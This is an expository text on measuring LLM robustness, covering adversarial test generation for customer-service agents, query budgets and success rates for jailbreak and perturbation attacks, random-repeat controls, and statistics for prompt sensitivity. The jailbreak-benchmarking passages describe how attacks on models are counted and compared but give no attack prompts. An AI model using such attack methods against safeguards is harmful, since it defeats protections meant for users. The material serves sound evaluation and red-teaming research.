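A customer-service agent has rules to follow but no reference answer to match. In *AdaT2*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the expected behaviour into each test. In one example, a user with two business-class flights in a reservation asks to move only the first to economy. The airline requires the same cabin class throughout a reservation, so the agent passes if it refuses the change and fails if it makes the change. A language model reads the conversation and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

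The tester cannot see the agent's rules, so AdaT2 holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts statements of the rules from its replies. This assumes that the agent usually describes its rules correctly. If it always misstates a rule, the test will treat the mistake as the expected behaviour.

AdaT2 then combines these statements with a catalogue of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". For the retail agent, 126 statements gave 11,466 combinations, while a run could try at most 400. The program picks the statement whose embedding is least similar to those it has already used in such tests. It picks the instruction k with the highest score:

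score(k) = q(θₖ) × q(μₖ) × 0.5^m

Here θₖ is the probability that the instruction can apply to a statement, μₖ is the average reward of the resulting tests, and m is the number of times the program has already tried the instruction. Each q is an optimistic estimate from the results so far. At the ninth attempt, for example, θₖ or μₖ has a 90% probability of being no higher than its q. An instruction with few results has a wide range of plausible values, which raises its optimistic estimates. The last factor halves an instruction's score after every use, which spreads the attempts over more instructions.

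AdaT2 gives a reward of 1 for a pass, 0.5 for an inconclusive verdict and 0 for a fail. An attack would reward fails instead, but AdaT2 screens for usable tests, and a fail may come from a badly written test or a mistaken judge.

AdaT2 needed about 52 attempts to produce 50 changed tests for the airline agent and about 53 for the retail agent. Random selection needed 23 more attempts for the airline agent and 18 more for the retail agent. Most of this reduction came from AdaT2's initial estimates of which instructions usually apply. A version that never learned from its results needed three more attempts than AdaT2 for the airline agent and one fewer for the retail agent, although fewer of its airline tests were valid. Bayesian optimisation needed about as many attempts as AdaT2, but it used a single instruction for 95% of its airline attempts.

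Almost all the avoided attempts were combinations that the test-writing model rejected as inapplicable. Such combinations use a call to that model but never reach the agent, so the number of conversations with the agent hardly changed.

AdaT2 produced 1,176 tests across four agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 74% to 88% of each agent's tests were valid. A human expert confirmed a fault in 12 conversations, or about one for every 98 tests. Ten of those conversations came from changed tests, even though the reward discourages instructions that expose faults.

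Lin and colleagues also planted eight faults in each of two agents by rewriting parts of their rules. AdaT2's tests detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent. An earlier method, AgentEval, detected five and two, respectively, with fewer than a third as many tests, so AdaT2's higher totals do not show that it finds more faults per query.

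## What an attack success rate, or a failed search, shows

An attack success rate depends on the query budget and on the permitted changes, so two published rates are often not comparable. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, cites two attacks with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. The survey calls it a fallacy to compare such figures directly if the query budgets and the largest permitted changes differ.

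### Success as a curve over the budget

Let qᵢ be the number of queries a search needs to find its first failure on base input i, and let qᵢ be infinite if it never finds one. For n inputs, the success rate at budget B is

success(B) = (number of inputs with qᵢ ≤ B) / n

Inputs on which the search finds nothing still count in n. Plotting success(B) against B gives a curve that never falls. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of curve to compare optimisation algorithms.

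Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 inputs. The quick attack finds failures on 40 inputs after 30 queries each, and runs out of candidates on the other 60 after 50 queries each. The slow attack finds failures on 10 inputs after 40 queries each and on another 70 after 200 queries each. It finds nothing on the last 20 after 500 queries each.

| Budget per input | Quick attack | Slow attack |
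|---|---|---|
| 50 queries | 40% | 10% |
| 500 queries | 40% | 80% |

The quick attack has the higher success rate at 50 queries, but the slow one does at 500. A tester can also fix the success rate and compare the queries needed to reach it. The quick attack takes 30 queries per input to reach 40% success, and the slow one takes 200. Hansen and colleagues generally prefer to fix the success rate because they can then say, for example, that one attack is "seven times faster".

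### Averages that leave out unsuccessful searches

Many papers report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. This makes an attack that stops early seem to need fewer queries, because the average leaves out the hard inputs. The table shows the effect of stopping the slow attack at 50 queries.

| Measure | Quick attack | Slow attack, stopped at 50 | Slow attack, stopped at 500 |
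|---|---|---|---|
| Average over successes | 30 | 40 | 180 |
| All queries ÷ successes | 105 | 490 | 305 |

Stopping the slow attack early raises the number of queries per failure found from 305 to 490, because 90 unsuccessful searches use 50 queries each. The attack appears to need fewer queries if only successful searches are counted, since their average falls from 180 to 40.

The second row is the measure that Hansen and colleagues use. If s is the success rate, it equals

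cost per success = (average over successes) + ((1 − s) / s) × (average over unsuccessful searches)

For the slow attack stopped at 50, this is 40 + (0.9/0.1) × 50 = 490. Hansen and colleagues interpret the result as the expected number of queries when an algorithm is restarted until it succeeds, which assumes that all the runs face equally hard problems. Texts vary in difficulty, and some may have no failing variant at all, so for a set of texts the figure is the average number of queries per failure found.

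Another method counts every unsuccessful search as using the full budget. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, first reports averages over successes and then recalculates them with 10,000 queries for each unsuccessful attack. In the example, with a budget of 500, this method gives an average of 312 queries per input for the quick attack and 244 for the slow one. It is a reasonable way to compare attacks under a shared budget, but it estimates a bill poorly because it includes queries that the quick attack never sent.

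### What belongs in the count

The number of queries also depends on which stages of the attack a paper counts. The table gives invented figures for one film review.

| Stage | Queries |
|---|---|
| Initialisation, such as labelling the base input or finding a random start | 6 |
| Ranking the words | 20 |
| Trying substitutes | 45 |
| Retries after blocked or unusable answers | 4 |
| Repeats of the base input | 10 |
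| Validation, by repeating the final text | 10 |
| Total | 95 |

A paper that counts only the substitution step would report 45 queries, less than half the total. The total should also include any queries the tester made to train a predictor on the target model's answers.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar rules for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Under these rules, every answer the target generates counts, including refusals, blocked answers and answers from a warm-up phase. If one request returns several independent answers, each counts separately.

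A report needs to list calls to other models separately from queries to the target. An attack may use a substitute model to rank candidates, a helper model to write them and a judge to grade the answers. These may run on the tester's own hardware or on a cheaper API, and a combined total would hide the trade-off between target queries and other calls. In one test by He and colleagues, two methods reached a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. One needed a single query to the target per request but about 17 calls to a helper model, while the other needed up to 13 queries and about 7 helper calls. Which method is cheaper depends on the price of each model.

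### Eleven attacks under a shared budget

He and colleagues argue for comparing attacks at the same number of queries to the target. Every black-box attack has to query the target, but only some use helper models. Providers also limit request rates and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. A tester can count queries exactly but doesn't know how much computation a closed model uses. He and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out token use, prices and the human work of designing an attack.

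One study tested 11 published attacks on five models that are no longer current, with up to 100 queries per request. Rankings changed substantially with the query budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded more often than another at five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but less often at 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). In an average over all five models, the attack that ranked last of eight at one query ranked third at five and sixth at 100. One attack led at every budget. More elaborate attacks were not consistently better than simple ones.

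To check whether a few unusual requests caused these patterns, the researchers resampled the requests 2,000 times with replacement and recalculated the curves for two of the models. The overall shapes held, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets, so small differences between attacks are weak evidence that one is better. The ranges do not account for variation from rerunning the attacks or for errors by the judge.

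Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, another old model. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points after the researchers limited both to five answers per request. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the five-answer limit may explain only part of the change.

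### Resending the unchanged input

When a model samples its answers at random, an attack can succeed without its changes having any effect. If each query has a probability p of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in K independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a model mislabels a film review 3% of the time. An attack that sends 50 variants has a 78% chance of getting a wrong label even if its word changes have no effect. The random-repeat control measures this by resending the unchanged input as many times as the attack queries the model, with the same settings and the same judge. If the attack succeeds on 85% of inputs and the control on 78%, the changes to the text explain little of the success.

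Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer that counted as a success.

| How the study judged answers | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with detailed scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |

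Some of the answers that passed were incoherent, and one of the researchers estimated from an informal reading that the true figure was about 42%. Repeats therefore produced some real failures, but they also gave each judge 100 chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of answers has a 63% chance of wrongly passing at least one in 100 independent answers. The researchers recommend reporting this control next to the usual single-answer baseline.

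The control is sometimes needed even at temperature 0. In *Code Roulette* (2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned nearly identical programs when given the same prompt again at that setting, but the programs from Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku varied more.

The control shows how often chance alone produces a success across a set of inputs. To check a particular failing text, the tester can send it and the base input 20 times each and compare the failure rates. These have to be new queries, because the search selected the text for producing a wrong answer, and including that answer would exaggerate the difference.

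### Zero failures in a random sample

The earlier limit of about 1% after 299 random variants without a failure is one case of a general rule. If a share p of variants fail, n randomly drawn variants all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With zero failures in 100 random variants, the bound is 2.95%, or about 3%. With 1,000 variants it is 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases does not show that a drug never causes the effect.

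The bound applies only to the kind of variants the tester drew. A hundred synonym swaps in one restaurant review provide no bound for typing errors or for other reviews. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) gives the example of an automated testing program that cannot simulate a low battery and so will never find a bug that a low battery triggers.

The judge also has to recognise failures. If it catches only 60% of them, zero detected failures in 100 variants limits the rate of detected failures to about 3%, and so the true failure rate to about 5% (3% / 0.6).

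Böhme also describes how to use the variety of answers to estimate the probability that the next test produces a new kind of answer. The tester sorts the answers to n random tests into kinds and counts the kinds that appeared exactly once, f₁. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n. For example, if four kinds appeared once each in 200 tests, the estimate is 2%. If no test has failed, any failure would be a new kind of answer, so f₁/n is also an estimated upper bound on the probability that the next random test fails.

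### Zero failures in an adaptive search

The 3/n rule does not apply to a search that uses each answer to choose the next text. Such a search may send 100 texts that all share the same first three substitutions and so cover only a small part of the search space. Böhme notes that the usual statistics assume independent tests from a fixed distribution, and adaptive searches break that assumption. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme measured the resulting bias in automated software testing, where it was large early on and shrank as the number of tests grew. An attack that stops after a few hundred queries may end while the bias is still large.

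An adaptive search that finds no failures therefore sets no bound on failures among the texts it did not try. In the earlier example of ten words with four substitutes each, the first round of full greedy search tries all 40 texts with one changed word. If none fails, no single swap changed the answer when each text was queried once. Nearly ten million texts with two or more changes remain, and hundreds more queries would leave almost all of them untested.

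A random sample and an adaptive search can also give different results for the same input and both be correct. If one variant in 10,000 fails, that space contains nearly 1,000 failing texts, and a good search may find one quickly, but a random sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one. The search result matters more if someone may deliberately look for failures. For users who aren't trying to break the model, the sample is more relevant.

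### Counting ordinary paraphrases to the first failure

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, studied ordinary users who describe the same programming task in slightly different words. For each of 900 Java tasks, a program replaced up to five words with related words, which gave an average of 236 paraphrases. It sent the model the paraphrases closest to the original description first, and stopped when the model wrote code that behaved differently from its code for the original.

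The first such paraphrase typically had two or three changed words. The average was 13 to 17 queries per task, depending on the model and the measure of distance. The four models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, so the numbers do not apply to current models. Local computation took most of the time, since each query took about 18 seconds, while generating and running tests for the resulting program took more than five minutes.

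The study tested the nearest paraphrases first, and tasks differed in difficulty, so its average of 14 queries measures how far a paraphrase can be from the original description before the program changes. It does not give the failure rate for a typical user's wording. An average of 14 queries would correspond to a failure rate of about 7% if every paraphrase had the same independent chance of failing.

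Some of the failures may not be the model's fault. One paraphrase described a program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character", because the word-substitution program used the wrong meaning of "character". Paul and colleagues allowed poor word choices on purpose because users make them too, but this one changes the task. The algorithm also sends each description only once, so random variation alone could produce a different program. A different program is also not always worse, since the original may have been wrong.

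The number of attempts also matters for ordinary paraphrases. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, answered factual questions and paraphrases of them. With one paraphrase per question, it failed on 84 questions (34%). With five, it failed at least once on 182 questions (74%). If each paraphrase had an independent 34% chance of causing a failure, the second figure would have been about 87%. The observed 74% suggests that the model fails on some questions under many wordings and on others under few.

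## Measuring how much a change of wording changes the answers

Suppose a tester asks a model for advice about a patient's cholesterol, then adds "Act as a nurse" to the prompt and gets different advice. Because the model samples its answers at random, the tester cannot tell from one answer to each prompt whether the edit caused the difference. The tester has to compare the distribution of the model's answers to the original prompt with the distribution of its answers to the perturbed one.

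When the answers are labels or numbers, the tester can count how often each one occurs. Free text is harder to compare because the same answer rarely appears twice word for word. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with distribution-based perturbation analysis, which compares how similar the answers are to one another.

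### The method step by step

1. The tester sends the base input k times and the perturbed input k times, which takes 2k queries.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector. A program computes the cosine similarity of each pair of answers to the base input. These k(k − 1)/2 values form the null distribution P₀, which shows how much the answers vary without any edit.
3. The program also computes the similarity between every base answer and every perturbed answer. These k² values form the distribution P₁.
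4. The distance between P₀ and P₁ is the effect size, ω. If the edit does nothing, a base answer should resemble the perturbed answers about as much as it resembles the other base answers, and ω should be small.
5. To get a p-value, the program pools all 2k answers, deals them at random into two groups of k and recalculates ω. It repeats this many times without sending any new queries. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

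For the distance, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

ω = ½ Σ P₀ ln(P₀ / M) + ½ Σ P₁ ln(P₁ / M), where M = (P₀ + P₁) / 2

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they do not overlap at all.

### An example with ten answers

Suppose k is 5 and all five answers to the base input recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. After the edit, one answer recommends a statin and four recommend a change of diet. For simplicity, assume that two answers have a similarity of 0.9 if they make the same recommendation and 0.6 if they don't.

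All ten pairs of base answers have a similarity of 0.9. Of the 25 pairs that combine a base answer with a perturbed one, 5 have a similarity of 0.9 and 20 have 0.6. The effect size is

ω = ½ ln(1 / 0.6) + ½ [0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.4)] = 0.42

There are 252 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five, and six of them give an ω at least this large, so the p-value is 6/252, or 2.4%.

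The result depends on which prompt counts as the base prompt, because the method never compares the perturbed answers with one another. If the tester swaps the two sets of answers, ω falls to 0.09 and the p-value doubles to 4.8%. The method fails completely when the base answers split evenly. If half recommend a statin and half a diet, about half of the pairs of base answers agree. About half of the pairs made up of one base answer and one perturbed answer also agree, even if every perturbed answer recommends a statin. More queries do not help, but running the test in both directions does, as long as the tester corrects for having run two tests.

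Testers who try many edits need a correction too, because every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.625% for eight edits and a 5% threshold. Five answers per prompt are then too few, because even a complete switch from statins to diets would give a p-value of 2/252, or 0.8%. With six answers per prompt, the same switch would give 0.2%, which is below the threshold. The tester can reuse the base answers for every edit, so with k answers per prompt, eight edits take 9k queries instead of 16k.

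### What the case studies found

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, preceded by an instruction to play one of eight roles. They expected the four medical roles, such as a doctor or nurse, not to change the answers, and the other four, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. The table shows how many roles had a p-value below 5% for five of the models, none of which is current.

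| Model | Medical roles with a significant change | Other roles with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The paper concludes that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-3.5. The paper also counts significant results without correcting for multiple comparisons across the eight roles. With a correction, two of the five significant results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 would disappear, and only GPT-4's result for the comedian role would be certain to remain.

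Rauba and colleagues ran their experiments with five random seeds by default but do not give k, the number of answers per prompt. Without k, readers cannot work out how many queries the experiments used or how small a change the test could have detected.

The choice of embedding model changed the conclusions. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's ada-002, but all eight roles did with each of three other models. The effect sizes were more informative than significance, at 0.02 to 0.09 for the medical roles and 0.35 to 0.48 for the child. They can be compared only within one embedding model, because ada-002 gave 0.17 to 0.21 for medical roles that had no significant effect.

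In another case study, the researchers changed details in descriptions of patients at risk of heart disease. Some changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a new diabetes diagnosis, should. On a conference poster, Rauba and colleagues report that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the relevant changes 23% of the time for Mistral 7B, the best result, and 4% of the time for GPT-3.5, no better than chance. The models may have ignored the new details, or the test may have missed changes in their advice.

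A third case study, which compared other models' answers with GPT-4's, suggests that the test had little power. It found no significant difference between the answers of GPT-4 and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image descriptions (p = 0.37). The two models are so different that the test should have easily distinguished them.

An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), also tested paraphrases and reported significant changes for 15% of them with GPT-4 and 5% with GPT-3.5. A valid test would flag about 5% even if the paraphrases had no effect. The p-values are also doubtful because that version shuffled the similarity scores instead of the answers. Scores that share an answer are correlated, which is why the 2025 paper changed the procedure.

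### Changes that the similarity score misses

Suppose an edit makes a model recommend 7.5 mg of a drug instead of 75 mg in a 300-word answer. The two answers have almost the same embedding, so P₀ and P₁ are almost the same, and the test will probably report no difference. Rauba and colleagues assume that embeddings preserve meaning, but the results of Frias and of Deng and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly for negations and numbers.

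A poor embedding makes the test unable to detect some changes, but it does not raise the false alarm rate, because the shuffles use the same similarity scores. The 2025 paper therefore interprets a non-significant result as no detectable shift under the chosen similarity measure, not as proof that the answers are the same.

If the tester knows which part of the answer matters, a program can extract that part from each answer and count how often each value appears. Suppose all 20 answers to the base input give a dose of 75 mg, but only 12 of 20 answers to the perturbed input do. Randomly shuffling the 40 doses between the two inputs produces a gap that large about 0.3% of the time, so this is strong evidence of a change. Counting doses would not reveal whether the model had also stopped mentioning side effects. Embeddings are more useful when the tester does not know what might change.

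### Drops and ranges in Brittlebench

A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so measuring its sensitivity takes many questions as well as many wordings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues divide perturbations into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
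- Augmentation adds text such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question.

The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording to the worst perturbation in each group. The range is the gap between the best and worst accuracy. All figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt. None of the models is current.

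| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average drop | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
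| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, while the effect of padding varied widely. The drops depend on how strong the perturbations are. For typing errors, the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, which is a higher error rate than most users have. A group with more perturbations is also more likely to include a very harmful one, so comparisons between groups are rough.

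For most models, the range is close to the drop, which means hardly any perturbation improved on the original wording. Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. Paraphrasing caused it no average drop, but its range was 2.4 points, so some paraphrases helped.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlations, which are lower when the order changes more, were 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks, and 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

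### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's answers vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the wording changes. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Romanou and colleagues split its variance in two:

Var(Y) = (variance of the questions' average scores) + (average variance within a question)

The second term measures how much correctness changes between wordings of the same question. Its share of the total is the brittleness score. Here is a small example with three questions and four wordings:

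| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average score | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the answers are correct, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance of the three average scores is 0.167, and the average variance within a question is 0.083. The brittleness score is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

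Brittleness was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once. The table could look the same if the model answered question B at random under every wording, so each prompt must be run several times to separate the effect of wording from chance.

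A model can have a high brittleness score even if it rarely changes its answers. Suppose a model gets every question right under 99 out of 100 wordings. All of its variance is within questions, so its brittleness is 100%, although its accuracy is 99%. A model that gets the same half of the questions right under every wording has a brittleness of zero.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends three summaries that are easier to interpret. Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model answers correctly under every wording, expected accuracy is the average accuracy over wordings, and "any" accuracy counts a question if the model answers correctly under at least one. In the example, these are 33%, 50% and 67%. As wordings are added, strict accuracy can only fall and "any" accuracy can only rise, so comparisons between models need to use the same wordings.

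The number of distinct answers also cannot fall as wordings are added. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the number rose steadily as paraphrases were added, up to five per question, and took this as evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning. This is weak evidence, because the number would also rise if the answers varied randomly or the paraphrases changed the question.

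### How the answer is read

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how a program reads the answers. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions and limited the models to one token of output. Irrelevant words such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59% to 46% and GPT-5 nano's from 65% to 60%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

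*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested 12 prompt templates per benchmark and used a language model, instead of fixed answer-extraction rules, to judge whether each answer was correct. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) summarize the results in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They write that the extraction rules had caused much of the sensitivity to wording reported earlier, and that model rankings agreed across templates once a language model graded the answers.

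*Brittlebench* asked models to answer its multiple-choice questions with a letter, so the drops it measured might also shrink if models answered freely. One of its tests suggests that they would not disappear. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, the average drop from three harmful word-level perturbations fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Estimating 100 prompts from 200 queries

Running every question under every wording is expensive. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so 100 prompt templates give 25,000 combinations, which would cost $675 at the earlier price of 2.7 cents per query. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which queries a small sample of the combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

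With 200 queries for 100 templates, each template gets only two questions. Its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it depends heavily on whether the two questions were easy. PromptEval corrects for this with a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the quality of template i and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. With a template of quality θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty β = 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty β = 2. A program estimates the θ and β values from all 200 answers together, so each answer also improves the estimates for other templates and questions.

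To spread the queries evenly, PromptEval picks a template with the fewest queries so far and pairs it with a question that has had the fewest. It then combines each template's observed answers with the formula's predictions for the remaining questions. For example, the model might answer both of a template's questions correctly, while the formula predicts an average of 62% for the other 248. The template's estimated score is then (2 + 248 × 0.62) / 250 = 62.3%, rather than the 100% given by the two observed answers alone.

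Two answers are still too few to estimate a template's quality, θ, so the better versions of PromptEval predict θ from features of the template, such as colons and line breaks, or from its embedding. The answers collected with one template then also help estimate θ for templates with similar features.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for which they had complete results, using between 200 and 1,600 queries per test. Two hundred queries, about 1% of the combinations, were enough to estimate the median template's score accurately. The best and worst templates needed more queries, because an extreme score based on only a few answers may be due to chance.

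The formula assumes that a better template is better for every question, but a template might improve the answers to long questions and worsen the answers to short ones. The proof that the estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and questions grow also depends on this assumption. A tester can check the assumption by querying some extra combinations of template and question and comparing the answers with the formula's predictions.

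The method also works for language models that act as judges. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 judging prompts and had it score the answers of four models. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the prompts. Using about 2% of the 80,500 possible judgments, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores much more accurately than raw averages did.

More recent work confirms that the wording of judging prompts matters but does not identify a reliable style. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted the differences among 50 judging prompts into six types, such as the judge's role and the output format, and found that none consistently led to higher agreement between models. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) paraphrases the instructions that two models receive before a judge compares their answers. Neither study replaces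 PromptEval's sampling method, and *Brittlebench* runs whole benchmarks under each perturbation.

### Searching for the best and worst format

Sometimes a tester needs only the accuracy of the best and worst prompt formats. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call the difference between the two the spread. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates formats using rules that change only separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. For example, it might turn "Passage: … || Answer: …" into "PASSAGE … ANSWER …" on separate lines.

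FormatSpread spends half of the query budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. It uses Thompson sampling, which works as follows in the search for the best:

1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution of its true accuracy, based on the answers so far.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution.
3. It tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of new questions.
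4. It updates that format's distribution and returns to step 2.

Suppose format A has answered 15 of 20 questions correctly and format B has answered 12 of 20. If the program started with no preference between them, the value it draws for B will be higher than the value for A about one time in six. The program therefore sends most queries to A but still sends some to B, in case B's low score was bad luck. To find the worst format, the program instead picks the format with the lowest value.

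Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 queries. Sclar and colleagues came within one percentage point of the true spread with 51,200, which would cost about $1,400 at 2.7 cents per query. PromptEval needs only a few hundred queries to estimate a median. Before reporting the spread, a tester can run the best and worst formats found on all the questions, so that their scores don't depend on which questions were sampled. The difference between those scores is a lower bound on the true spread, because the search may have missed a more extreme format.

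The spreads on older models were large. Across 53 tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and Llama 2 13B reached 76 points on one task. A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, so using the same format for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points under one format, a second format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time.

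### Whether tools make comparisons more stable

A calculator returns the same result however the user words the question, so giving models such tools might make comparisons between them less dependent on wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, five wordings and five subjects: molecules, graphs, music, financial tables and mathematics. For each pair of models, they measured the gap in accuracy under every wording. The pair's spread is the largest gap minus the smallest, where a gap counts as negative if the two models swap order.

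Tools often increased the spread. The spread was significantly wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of 60 comparisons on molecules and in a quarter to two fifths of those in the other subjects. It was narrower in only two comparisons overall. With tools, 4 of 15 pairs in molecules, 4 of 15 in music and 2 of 15 in mathematics changed order by more than five points in each direction, while no pairs did so without tools.

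For questions about molecules, answers varied mainly because some wordings led models to use the tools less often. For example, Qwen3 8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule and had a tool that returned the number. It used the tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

A model's accuracy under a wording follows from how often it calls a tool:

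accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model is always right when it calls a tool and right half the time otherwise. If it calls a tool on 90% of questions under one wording and 60% under another, its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The change in wording would then move it from above to below a second model that scores 90% under both.

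To check this explanation, the researchers put the tool's output in the prompt, so the models did not have to call the tool. The median spread for molecules was then 0.02, compared with 0.17 when the models made the calls. The researchers also changed the setup in several ways. The table shows how much the call rate varied between wordings for two of the models, and how many of 12 comparisons had a wider spread than answers without tools.

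| Setup for molecules | Qwen3 8B: variation in call rate | Llama 3.1 8B: variation in call rate | Wider spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls written as plain text | 43 points | 22 points | 10 of 12 |
| Half of the tool results replaced by wrong ones | 42 points | 23 points | 0 of 12 |
| Instruction about the output format removed | 35 points | 8 points | 7 of 12 |
| Different description of the tools | 7 points | 0 points | 0 of 12 |
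| The model's built-in format for tool calls | 0 points | 0 points | 0 of 12 |

When the tools returned wrong results, the models still called them at very different rates, but a call no longer helped much, so the extra spread disappeared. With the built-in format, the models tested called a tool on every question. Most current applications connect models to tools this way, so the plain-text results probably overstate the problem for simple lookups.

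The built-in format did not solve the problem for tables and mathematics. In these subjects, the tools returned intermediate values that the model still had to combine, and differences in call rates explained less than a tenth of the variation. Some pairs remained more sensitive to wording, and most models were less accurate with plain-text tools than when they reasoned without them.

A spread over five wordings can only stay the same or grow as the tester adds more. With ten wordings, the median increase was a factor of 2.9 for molecules with tools and 1.1 for direct answers. The five-wording figures therefore understate how much the gap between two tool-using models can change.

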